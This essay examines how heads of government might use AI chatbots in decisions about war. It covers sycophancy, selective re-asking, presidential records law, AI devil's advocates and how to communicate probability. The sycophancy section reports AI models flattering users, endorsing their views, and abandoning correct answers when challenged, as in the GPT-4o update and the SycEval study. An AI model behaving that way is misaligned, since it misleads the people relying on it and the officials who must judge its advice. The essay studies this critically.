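A journalist from the news agency Aju Press asked the AI ethics scholar Joanna Bryson whether researching a legal question with a chatbot differs in principle from displaying its answer to lend authority to an argument. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, replied that people should always show where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. This is harder with chatbots because, as she points out, there is no reason to believe that the sources a model lists are what produced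 its answer. Readers can still check whether those sources support the answer. For Lee's legal claim, that takes a few minutes with the statute, but for a claim about an enemy's intentions, there may be nothing the public can look up.

### Sycophancy

Lee knew which answer he wanted, but a leader who sincerely wants advice can get the same kind of endorsement, because models tend to please the person asking. This sycophancy comes largely from the part of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. Developers show raters two answers to the same question and record which they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If raters tend to like answers that share their opinions, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, though nobody intended it.

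A slight preference can be enough. Suppose that, between two otherwise equal answers, raters pick the agreeable one 55 per cent of the time, which makes the odds 55 to 45. In the standard method, developers also apply a penalty that discourages the model from straying far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, full training multiplies the model's earlier odds of agreeing by

(55 / 45)^(1 / penalty weight)

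With a penalty weight of 0.1, the multiplier is (55 / 45)¹⁰, or about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree about 88 per cent of the time. Real training is messier, because developers also reward accuracy and usually stop well short of the theoretical end point.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that, in real ratings, agreement with the user's existing views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose.

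The best-known example of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. Users had posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business plans. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Routine test results looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

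For *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues disputed three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 44 per cent of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15 per cent. If a model changed a forecast about war in the same way, nobody could tell at the time whether the new forecast was better or worse.

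Myra Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, even when the user described deceiving someone. People who discussed a quarrel with an agreeable model became more certain that they were right and less willing to resolve it, and they trusted that model more. If leaders react similarly, a president comparing two AI advisers might keep the more agreeable one even if its advice is worse.

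Developers have made some progress in reducing sycophancy. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6 per cent of the time on one test, compared with 14.5 per cent for its predecessor. But three of the six newer models that Pradhan and colleagues tested still mostly followed the user's leaning. The problem therefore depends heavily on the model. None of these tests involved a head of government asking about war.

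A leader's questions about war are likely to reveal a preference. "We have to hit those sites before they move them, don't we?" already contains an answer. The context may also reveal the preference if the system remembers that the leader spent last week complaining about a neighbouring country's provocations. The system's agreement then feels to the leader like a second opinion, and the leader may tell the cabinet in good faith that the analysis supports a strike.

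In November 2026, Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, warned in TIME about AI advice to presidents. Her earlier book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) gives a reason to expect trouble. It compares how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an opponent's intentions before the Second World War and during the Cold War. The agencies mostly counted weapons and forces, while leaders relied on vivid personal impressions, such as those from meetings with the other side's leader, and on information that fitted what they already believed. A chatbot's fluent answer to the president's own question is closer to a personal impression than a table of missile numbers is.

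### Asking again

Even a model with no sycophancy at all would eventually endorse most policies, because its answers vary. If a model backs a policy with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one endorsement in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 30 per cent of a model's memos favour a strike and the rest oppose it, a leader who requests five memos has about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one in favour.

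| Attempts | Model backs the strike 10% of the time | Model backs it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |

The attempts are roughly independent only if each one starts a new conversation with the same prompt. If the leader argues with the model inside one conversation, sycophancy will probably raise the chance of a favourable answer with each attempt. Changing the wording can also raise it. If a new wording raises the chance to 50 per cent per attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 97 per cent. If the model's answer is against the strike in every run, repeating the same question will not produce a favourable one.

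The cabinet is misled because it sees only the memo. Suppose the model backs sound strikes 70 per cent of the time and unsound ones 30 per cent of the time, and ministers initially think this strike is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If the prime minister asked once and reports the endorsement, they should put the chance that the strike is sound at 70 per cent. If the prime minister asked five times and would have shown them any favourable answer, the chance is only about 55 per cent, because at least one of five answers would usually favour even an unsound strike. If they learn that one answer was for the strike and four were against, it falls to 7 per cent.

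Bryson tries several independent models on hard questions, preferably from different countries, much as she would consult people from different academic backgrounds. This is a good habit for someone who weighs all the answers, but a leader looking for support could use it to raise the chance that at least one model agrees.

Even before AI, governments could seek out analysis that supported what they wanted to do. When the CIA doubted that Iraq had close ties to al-Qaeda, a Pentagon office under Douglas Feith produced its own assessments, with some conclusions that went further than the intelligence agencies' consensus, and briefed senior officials on them. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found this inappropriate but not illegal. The work took months and required a staff, whom an inspector could later interview. A leader can have five conversations with a chatbot in an afternoon and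 may be the only witness to them.

### Testing whether the advice mattered

An inquiry would start by comparing the dates of the decision and the advice. If the prime minister ordered aircraft to forward bases on Monday and first questioned the model on Wednesday, the model's answer can't have caused the order. By this test, Lee's post came far too late to shape his policy. The test is harder to apply to Iraq, because Bush and Blair moved towards war over many months. It can also mislead. A leader may move aircraft to keep an option open while still undecided, and advice that arrives before the formal decision may change nothing because the leader had privately decided long before.

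Unlike the dates, the prompts show whether the prime minister asked "Should we strike?" or "Write the case for striking", and how many answers came before the one that reached the cabinet. Asking for the case in favour is harmless if the leader presents it to others as a one-sided case. An inquiry should be more suspicious if the record contains four unfavourable answers that only the leader saw. Staff would need to keep abandoned conversations as well as finished ones, because a folder with only the final memo would look the same whether the leader asked once or twenty times.

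The hardest question to answer is whether a contrary analysis would have changed the decision. Blair answered it about Iraq six years after the invasion, when his answer could no longer be tested. A leader could answer it beforehand by writing down what finding would stop the strike, such as "I will call this off if the model puts the risk of a wider war above 40 per cent." Others could then check whether the leader kept that commitment. A leader who can't name any such finding is not looking for advice on whether to strike, but may still have good reasons to consult the model, such as learning how to limit the damage.

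Sometimes the evidence for military action is undermined before the action begins, and what happens next can show whether the decision depended on it. In an October 2026 letter to Trump (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026), Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia describe a CNN report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report alleged that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military prepared to intercept it. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. CNN called the episode a close call. If the preparations stopped because the claim was discredited, they had depended on the AI's output. By contrast, UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction by the following March, but the invasion went ahead.

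These tests establish only whether a government may honestly present the analysis as a reason for what it did. Advice can pass them and still be bad, as in the case of the Chinese ship, and failing them doesn't make the decision wrong.

### The demand for Trump's chatbot records

Raskin and Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote because of the report that Trump had asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture. They asked whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties. If so, they argued, the prompts and answers belong to the United States and he must preserve them. The demand also covers his staff and advisers, and other chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, adds that they requested a briefing by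 5 p.m. on 11 November. If Democrats held a House majority, the two men would be in line to chair their committees, with the power to issue subpoenas.

Their legal basis is the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after Watergate. It covers documentary material that the president, the president's immediate staff or certain advisory offices create or receive during official duties, but not purely private material. A question about capturing a foreign president seems plainly official, though some of what Trump reportedly asked about his legacy might be private. Officials who use private accounts for official electronic messages must copy them into the government's system within 20 days. The Act defines these as messages between individuals, so this rule arguably doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot, though the general duty to keep records would still apply.

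Raskin and Garcia objected that Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress, and so had brought a "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone" technology into foreign policy. They also warned that unsecured chatbots could expose military plans, and noted that Musk, who owns Grok, has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro. Finally, they warned that the people who design a chatbot can slant it, as Grok's failures in 2025 showed.

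The evidence doesn't yet support the first of these. The letter opens by asking whether Trump sought Grok's advice and a page later treats it as established. Even by Time's account, he asked only for a forecast, and nobody has shown that the answer influenced him. He also doesn't appear to have cited Grok to Congress or the public as grounds for the raid, so the episode isn't a clear case of using AI to justify military action either. But that uncertainty strengthens the case for keeping the records, because an inquiry would need to know when the conversation took place and how the questions were worded.

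A White House official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law," as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*. The official did not confirm that any transcript exists, or that the White House counts chatbot conversations as records it must legally keep. If Trump used Musk's phone or account, the only complete copy may belong to Musk's company.

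Even if the records were preserved, the public would wait years to see them. Under the Act, the public can first request a president's records five years after the president leaves office, and a president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to twelve years. Congressional committees can seek the records sooner. Public requests for records from Trump's second term would open in January 2034, eight years after the raid on Caracas.

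## AI as devil's advocate and as one voice among several

A cabinet that asks a model for objections to its plan is using the model as a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option regardless of their own view. The term comes from the Catholic official who used to argue against candidates for sainthood.

Suppose a cabinet discussing the seized supply ship and its 40 sailors leans towards a raid. In devil's advocacy, the president tells the transport minister to argue against the plan. In authentic dissent, the foreign minister argues against it because of a real fear that the sailors would die. In red teaming, a group of officers plays the foreign coastguard and looks for ways to defeat the raid. In multiple advocacy, ministers with comparable resources argue for rival options in front of the president, while a neutral manager oversees the debate.

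A devil's advocate only has to find faults, whereas an advocate in multiple advocacy must also defend an alternative. A model could easily do either job, but it is much less certain that anyone would treat it as a sincere dissenter.

### George's conditions

Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972). He did not expect departments to produce a fair debate by themselves, because a strong department can overwhelm a weak one. The executive therefore has to find an advocate for each option worth considering, make up for differences in the advocates' influence, expertise, information, analytical staff and bargaining skill, and correct breakdowns in the process before they affect the choice. George also thought the scheme needed the president's personal involvement and enough time for argument and reply.

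He warned that the advisory process can break down when advisers settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation. It can also break down when only a plan's supporters have tested its assumptions, as happened with the CIA's plan for the Bay of Pigs.

Destler's *Comment* (1972), published alongside George's article, discusses the considerable "limits and costs" of multiple advocacy. The president has to want the arguments and listen to them. The manager has to stay neutral, but national security advisers usually have strong views, and Marco Rubio now also runs one of the departments whose debates he would have to manage. Advisers who lose an open debate may also leak or stall. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later review of the research, describes presidents as trying to avoid both too much conformity and destructive conflict.

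AI could help most with the requirement that advocates have comparable resources. If the Pentagon has a large planning staff and the State Department has two people on the same problem, a model could help those two work out what their option would cost, find precedents and prepare for the Pentagon's objections. The Pentagon would also have a model, with better data, so the gap would probably narrow but not close. Several personas of one model would be a poor substitute for more human advocates, since *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that such groups agree more than the people they imitate.

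### George Ball on Vietnam

George Ball, the second-ranking official in Lyndon Johnson's State Department, opposed escalation in Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memo questioning the assumptions behind American policy and sent it to Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Johnson did not see it until an aide gave him a copy the following February. At a White House meeting on 21 July 1965, Ball told Johnson and his senior advisers that the United States could not win. A week later Johnson announced that he would raise the number of American troops in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

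James Thomson, who had worked on Asia at the State Department and the White House, argued in The Atlantic in 1968 that the administration had domesticated its dissenters. Ball's colleagues came to expect his objections and invited him to make them. Ball could feel he had done his duty, and the others could feel they had heard the case against escalation, but the policy stayed the same.

Ball rejected part of this account. In his memoirs he wrote that Johnson had called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not suspect a real split. He resented later writers who took the label literally.

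The label "devil's advocate" may have made Ball easier to ignore, but nobody can show that it did. Johnson questioned him closely at the July meeting and worried aloud that withdrawal would destroy American credibility. If that fear decided the matter, Ball would have lost even without the label. He also lacked the resources that George thought an advocate needs. He had written the 1964 memo largely on his own, while the Pentagon had whole staffs working on the opposing case.

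### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose intelligence officers had assumed that neither would go to war without a realistic hope of winning. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended a unit to challenge such assumptions, and military intelligence set one up. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

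INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 history of military intelligence's devil's advocate unit, written by three authors with access to internal documents. The history finds that the unit worked better when the head of military intelligence trusted its head. The unit depended for its standing on the organisation it was meant to challenge, and analysts shaken by its criticism could shut it out of their discussions. The history judges the unit less by whether its assessments proved right than by whether it made the analysts compete and state their assumptions. That is a sensible aim, but it makes it hard to tell whether the unit is useful or only a formality.

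The unit's most important test came in September 2023, shortly before Hamas attacked on 7 October, when the prevailing view was that Hamas did not want a war. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report, the head of the unit challenged that view four times in three weeks. The officer sent written assessments on 21 and 26 September, and made the same case at an annual intelligence conference on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence the next day. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering.

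These details come from a letter the officer wrote in December, after the attack had made the warnings look right. In it, the officer claims that both papers went to all the military and political decision-makers. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* states that senior officials ignored the papers and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of people. By the officer's account, the warnings gave a motive but no date, place or scale, so an official could have believed them and still not known what to do.

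Sincere dissent did no better than the devil's advocate. In CTC Sentinel (2024), Michel Wyss describes a non-commissioned officer in Israel's signals intelligence unit who warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely followed a captured plan to invade Israel. Her superiors called the scenario "totally imaginative", and a former head of military intelligence has argued that her warnings never reached the top. The devil's advocate apparently had the access to the country's leaders that she lacked, but made only a general argument, without specific evidence like hers.

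Wyss also notes the old problem that a devil's advocate will be wrong most of the time, so people start to treat the objections as routine. They are partly right to do so. Suppose ministers think a plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and a colleague sincerely objects to 60 per cent of flawed plans and 20 per cent of sound ones. If this colleague objects, ministers should raise their estimate that the plan is flawed to 75 per cent, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the fact that they object leaves the estimate at 50 per cent. Ministers can learn only from the content of the objection, so they have to take it seriously enough to examine it.

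### Assigned and sincere dissent in the laboratory

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that people also respond differently to the same argument when they know the dissenter was assigned to make it. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant considered a compensation case and read what appeared to be other people's arguments. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low, and in some versions another argued for a high award. Participants learned either that this person meant it or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical either way, but participants who had faced the devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for their original view afterwards, and showed less of the fresh thinking that sincere dissent provoked.

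*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) counted and rated the solutions that groups produced, and varied what the groups knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent did better than every version of the assigned role, including one in which the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. That version is close to Ball's situation, since his colleagues had good reason to think he meant what he said. The experiments measured thoughts and solutions but did not test whether groups avoided a disastrous choice.

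Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. A better argument might change a sincere opponent's mind, so the others have a reason to look for one.

The management scholar Charles Schwenk reached a more favorable conclusion about devil's advocates in a 1990 meta-analysis. He pooled laboratory experiments in which some people worked from an expert's plan alone and others also received a critique of its assumptions. The critique led to better decisions. Nemeth's findings don't contradict this, because she compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent, while Schwenk compared it with no dissent. A leader who reads only a model's memo is in much the same position as the people who saw only the expert's plan, so even an assigned critic would probably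 help.

Schwenk also looked at dialectical inquiry, in which the critic presents a complete counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. Its advantage over the expert's plan was less clear. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans, which could matter in a crisis that lasts only a day or two.

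### Language models as devil's advocates

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, used GPT-3.5 as a devil's advocate. They put 350 people into 120 small groups, which predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw a prediction from a separate AI system that the researchers had deliberately trained on incomplete data. That system was right 62.5 per cent of the time on most kinds of defendant and 37.5 per cent of the time on the kind missing from its training data.

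Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 challenged either the group's majority or the AI's prediction, and either asked a few questions at the start or argued throughout. Of these four versions, only the one that argued throughout against the AI's prediction significantly improved accuracy. The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations, and the margin of error around it almost included zero. Even if none of the four versions worked, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would appear significant.

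The gain came mainly on the familiar kinds of defendant. No version significantly reduced the groups' reliance on the AI when it was wrong. This is discouraging for war decisions, because a new crisis may differ in important ways from anything in a model's training. The groups that did best also rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates less helpful, so a president who judged an AI dissenter by how the meeting felt might drop one that was working.

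GPT-3.5's limitations may partly explain its weak effect on majorities. It sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." Its dissent may also have carried less weight because everyone knew it was assigned. The researchers had told people it was a devil's advocate and shown it as a red skull. A current model would argue better, but Nemeth's participants responded differently to identical arguments, so better arguments may not overcome the disadvantage of assigned dissent.

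Later studies are more encouraging about AI's effect on discussion than about its ability to persuade a majority. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, GPT-5 helped more groups choose the best job candidate. It could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate by offering an opposing argument. After each new message, the system rated how much each would help, and it stayed silent unless one scored above 70 out of 100. An opposing argument scored high when people agreed quickly and nobody had objected. Most participants saw at least one opposing argument, but nearly all saw summaries too, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the opposing arguments.

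Lee and colleagues studied groups of three seniors and one junior. When an AI posted a counterargument every eight turns, the seniors still mostly got their way, but the juniors felt less marginalised (2.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 without the AI). One junior no longer felt like the only person who stood out. The same team's *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reported similar relief, but one junior complained that the AI was a waste of energy if the outcome stayed the same.

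An AI's objections could help a human dissenter to speak up even if those objections persuade nobody. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people agreed with a unanimous group's obviously wrong answers far less often when one other person dissented. Lee's experiment does not show that an AI can fully play that role, since the juniors felt no safer about disagreeing than they had without the AI.

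### The case for an AI dissenter

The argument for using a model as devil's advocate is that it never tires, risks nothing by disagreeing, can argue any side and costs little.

A model can object to the fortieth draft of a plan as thoroughly as to the first. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that people find it hard to keep playing the antagonist among colleagues. But the model's persistence doesn't help if the others have stopped listening, and they can't learn which plans are bad from a model that objects to all of them. Staff could instead ask the model for a neutral assessment, repeat the request twenty times, and report how often it opposed the raid. Its objections would then be closer to sincere dissent than a devil's advocate's are, though none of these experiments tested whether people would treat them that way.

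Human dissent gets part of its force from the risk the dissenter takes. When a defence secretary threatens to resign over a raid, colleagues learn how strongly the secretary believes it will fail. A model's objection gives them no such evidence, because a president cannot end a model's career. The company that sells the model does have something to lose, including its contract, and could make the next version more agreeable.

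Good evidence supports the claim that a model can argue any side. All six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested argued for an assigned position at nearly full strength, whereas human devil's advocates often argue weakly for views they don't hold. If a model can write an equally good case for the raid, the persuasiveness of its case against the raid isn't evidence, and ministers should ignore it and look for facts they can check, such as the date the sailors were last seen.

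An AI devil's advocate costs little money, but it takes up the cabinet's time. In Chiang's experiment, groups with the most successful version wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate. The low cost could also make it easy for a president to install one, ignore it and later tell an inquiry that the cabinet had heard the other side, much as Thomson thought Johnson's officials had used Ball.

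The leader's power to switch the model off weakens all four claims. Johnson could have dismissed Ball, but reporters would have asked why, and Ball could have told them. A president could stop using an AI adviser without anyone outside the room noticing. The Israeli unit's history suggests that an AI dissenter would also work best under a leader who already wants to hear objections. Leaders who don't want to hear them need it more, and a rule could at least make it harder for them to remove it quietly.

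The better use of a model may be to help a person who already disagrees. Ball could have used one to check the Pentagon's estimates and prepare for Johnson's questions. The objection would still have come from someone who believed it and could defend it.

### One cabinet session

Suppose the cabinet meets at 6 p.m. to decide on the raid, and the raiding force would have to leave by midnight. Each minister has already written down a preference and a reason. The defence minister argues for the raid, and the foreign minister argues for talks through a neutral country. Both have used the government's model to prepare. The president asks questions but reveals no preference. The model contributes nothing at this stage, because an early recommendation could anchor the discussion.

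By 6.40 most ministers favour the raid. The cabinet secretary, who runs the meeting and has no department to defend, gives the model the plan and the notes of the discussion, and asks it for the three objections that would most damage the plan if true and the evidence that would settle each one. Everyone receives the answer at the same time, so the president cannot read it alone and set it aside. One objection is that the plan assumes the sailors are still on the ship, although the latest evidence is 31 hours old.

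The defence minister must answer the objection, because the plan is the defence ministry's. The head of intelligence, who did not write the plan, then tells the cabinet whether the answer is sound. The cabinet secretary asks whether any minister shares the objection. If the interior minister does, the objection has the backing of someone who believes it, can argue for it and could resign over it. The model gets another turn only if the facts change, because the groups in Chiang's study ignored the model when it repeated itself.

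The timing is risky because the ministers have committed themselves by 6.40, and Nemeth's work suggests that assigned dissent may only prompt them to find more reasons for the raid. Asking for the evidence that would settle each objection should help, because the defence minister can then look for that evidence instead of only defending the plan. For example, a drone could search for the sailors before midnight. If it showed that the coastguard had moved them ashore, the cabinet would have to drop the raid or plan a different one, even if every minister had dismissed the model's objection as routine.

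The president may want to skip the AI model's objections. A standing rule could let any minister ask for them anyway, and could require the cabinet secretary to record the president's reason for refusing the request. The president could still order a raid with an objection unanswered, but the minutes would show which ministers had agreed with it and what evidence was missing.

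## Telling a leader how likely something is

Even after hearing every objection to a raid, a cabinet has to judge how likely it is to work, and the briefing may not make that clear. On 3 February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Defense Secretary McNamara an evaluation that gave the CIA's plan to land exiles in Cuba a "fair chance of ultimate success". General David Gray, whose staff prepared the evaluation, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that they had put the odds at about 30 to 70 against. McNamara never received those numbers. Gray had expected readers to take "fair" to mean "not too good", but it can also mean "pretty good".

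The rest of the memo was gloomier than its best-known phrase, "fair chance". By its account, the landing should succeed against light opposition, but supplies would run short against "moderate, determined resistance", and the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or more troops arrived. "Fair chance" therefore combined at least two probabilities. If the exiles had a 60 per cent chance of holding a beachhead, and a 50 per cent chance of an uprising once they held it, their chance of both was 30 per cent (0.6 × 0.5).

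The memo also described an earlier plan to land near the town of Trinidad, which the CIA replaced with the Bay of Pigs plan in March. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, one answer at the inquiry after the defeat described the military view as a "reasonable chance of establishing a lodgment". That sounds more hopeful than "fair", and it refers only to getting ashore.

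### Fixing what the words mean

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes a similar confusion ten years earlier, when he helped to run the CIA office that wrote national intelligence estimates. In March 1951 the office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility" that year. The head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds that meant. He was jolted to hear 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, because he had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

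Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give each phrase a number. They began with eleven phrases, decided their evidence was too inexact to justify such fine distinctions, and settled on five bands between impossibility and certainty. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds analysts could not estimate, and did not want anyone to strengthen it with words like "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted, and one accused him of giving language a "bogus precision".

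Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, but the American and British governments each now have one. The American terms and their probability ranges come from a 2015 directive on analytic standards, and the British ones come from a "probability yardstick" that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains.

| Meaning | Kent | American | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95–100% |
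| Very or highly likely | none | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| About even ("realistic possibility" in Britain) | 40–60% | 45–55% | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Very or highly unlikely | none | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Almost no chance, or remote | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–5% |

The British yardstick has gaps between its ranges, so it has no term for an estimate of 78 per cent, which is "likely" on the American scale. A scale also works only if readers know it. Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that a CIA survey found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other terms.

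Language models learned these words mostly from ordinary writing, which doesn't tie them to set probabilities. Trump reportedly got an answer from Grok that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate Maduro's fall, and "probably" could have meant 55 per cent or 95. Officials can instruct a model to use the official bands, but this only standardises its vocabulary and doesn't show that events labelled "likely" happen 55 to 80 per cent of the time.

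### The bin Laden estimates

Numbers can confuse a president too. In spring 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, reconstruct the debate from journalists' books. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95 per cent, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60. Most of those present seemed to put it at about 80, but some put it at 40 or even 30. The lowest figure came from a red team told to question the evidence.

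President Obama reportedly complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and that his advisers were offering "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He called the odds roughly fifty-fifty. A week after the raid that killed bin Laden, he told 60 Minutes that it had been "a 55-45 situation" (WUSF, 2014).

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama should have received one number. They see no logical difference between a range and its average when the choice is whether to act. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which. If 40 per cent of the marbles in one urn are red and 80 per cent in the other, the chance of drawing red is 60 per cent. If the higher estimate is twice as credible as the lower, the chance rises to about 67 per cent.

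The average of the four estimates, 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent, is 69 per cent, well above Obama's figure. He seems to have given the low estimates too much weight. The red team's estimate deserved less weight than the others because its members had been told to be sceptical. Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted the analysts to weigh the estimates themselves, since they knew the evidence and one another better than the president did.

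The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, dispute that Obama had concluded the odds were fifty-fifty. It is at least plausible that he meant nobody knew, as people often do when they say "fifty-fifty". But he still had to decide whether to send the helicopters, and an admission of ignorance doesn't help with that decision.

Averaging also has limits, as Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge. Suppose two analysts both start by giving a war a 5 per cent chance. One learns that the suspected attacker is secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40. The average is 35, but an analyst who knew both facts would probably go above 40. AI advisers in two ministries could easily produce the same problem if they were given different files. In the Abbottabad case, the analysts had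 largely seen the same evidence, and Morell attributed their disagreement to past experience, which for him included the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons. A single number would have hidden that reason, which Obama might have wanted to question. It therefore seems better to give a president both the combined figure and the main cause of disagreement.

### Probability and confidence

The spread of estimates was also a poor way to tell Obama how solid the evidence was. Probability describes how likely a claim is to be true, while confidence describes how solid the basis for that estimate is. A person can be completely confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but an analyst who gives the same odds for a coup in a country that nobody at the agency has studied has little basis for the estimate. Under the American directive, analysts should not put a confidence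 level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a phrase such as "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think confidence is most useful to a leader as a measure of how far an estimate could move if the agencies gathered more information, which they call responsiveness. In a later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, they distinguish responsiveness from the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion, which people also call confidence. In their survey experiment, each of the three affected national security professionals' views of a risky decision differently, so a label of "medium confidence" alone leaves out information that decision makers use.

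### How likely is likely enough?

Whether 70 per cent is enough to act on depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose. Let B be the gain from using force if the claim is true, C the loss if it is false, and p the probability that it is true. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting is worth

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive only when p is greater than C / (B + C). If a mistaken strike would do three times as much harm as a justified one would do good, then B = 1 and C = 3, and the threshold is 75 per cent.

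The American band for "likely" runs from 55 to 80 per cent, which includes estimates on both sides of that threshold, so a president can't tell from the word alone whether to strike. If the analyst meant 78 per cent, the president should strike, but a president who assumes the middle of the band, 67.5 per cent, would hold back.

By the same reasoning, the dispute over Obama's arithmetic may have mattered little. If he ordered the raid believing the odds were about even, he must have thought success would be at least about as good as failure would be bad, and he would have made the same choice at 69 per cent. The choice between 50 and 69 per cent would have mattered if he had thought failure one and a half times as bad as success was good, because he would then have needed at least a 60 per cent chance of success to justify the raid.

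Leaders can often wait before deciding, so an estimate's responsiveness, or how much further work might change it, also matters. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine several briefings that all put the chance that bin Laden is present at 70 per cent. In one, a month of further work has a 35 per cent chance of proving that he is there, a 15 per cent chance of proving that he isn't, and a 50 per cent chance of changing nothing. In another, the estimate is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80 per cent after a month.

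With a threshold of 75 per cent, neither briefing justifies a raid today. Under the first, a president who waits will act only on proof. The chance of getting proof is 0.35 and a successful raid is worth 1, so waiting is worth 0.35. Under the second, the president will act only if the estimate reaches 80 per cent. A raid would then be worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the chance of reaching 80 per cent is one in three, so waiting is worth about 0.07. Both briefings give an estimate of 70 per cent, but waiting is worth about five times as much under the first, before subtracting the risk that bin Laden notices the surveillance and leaves.

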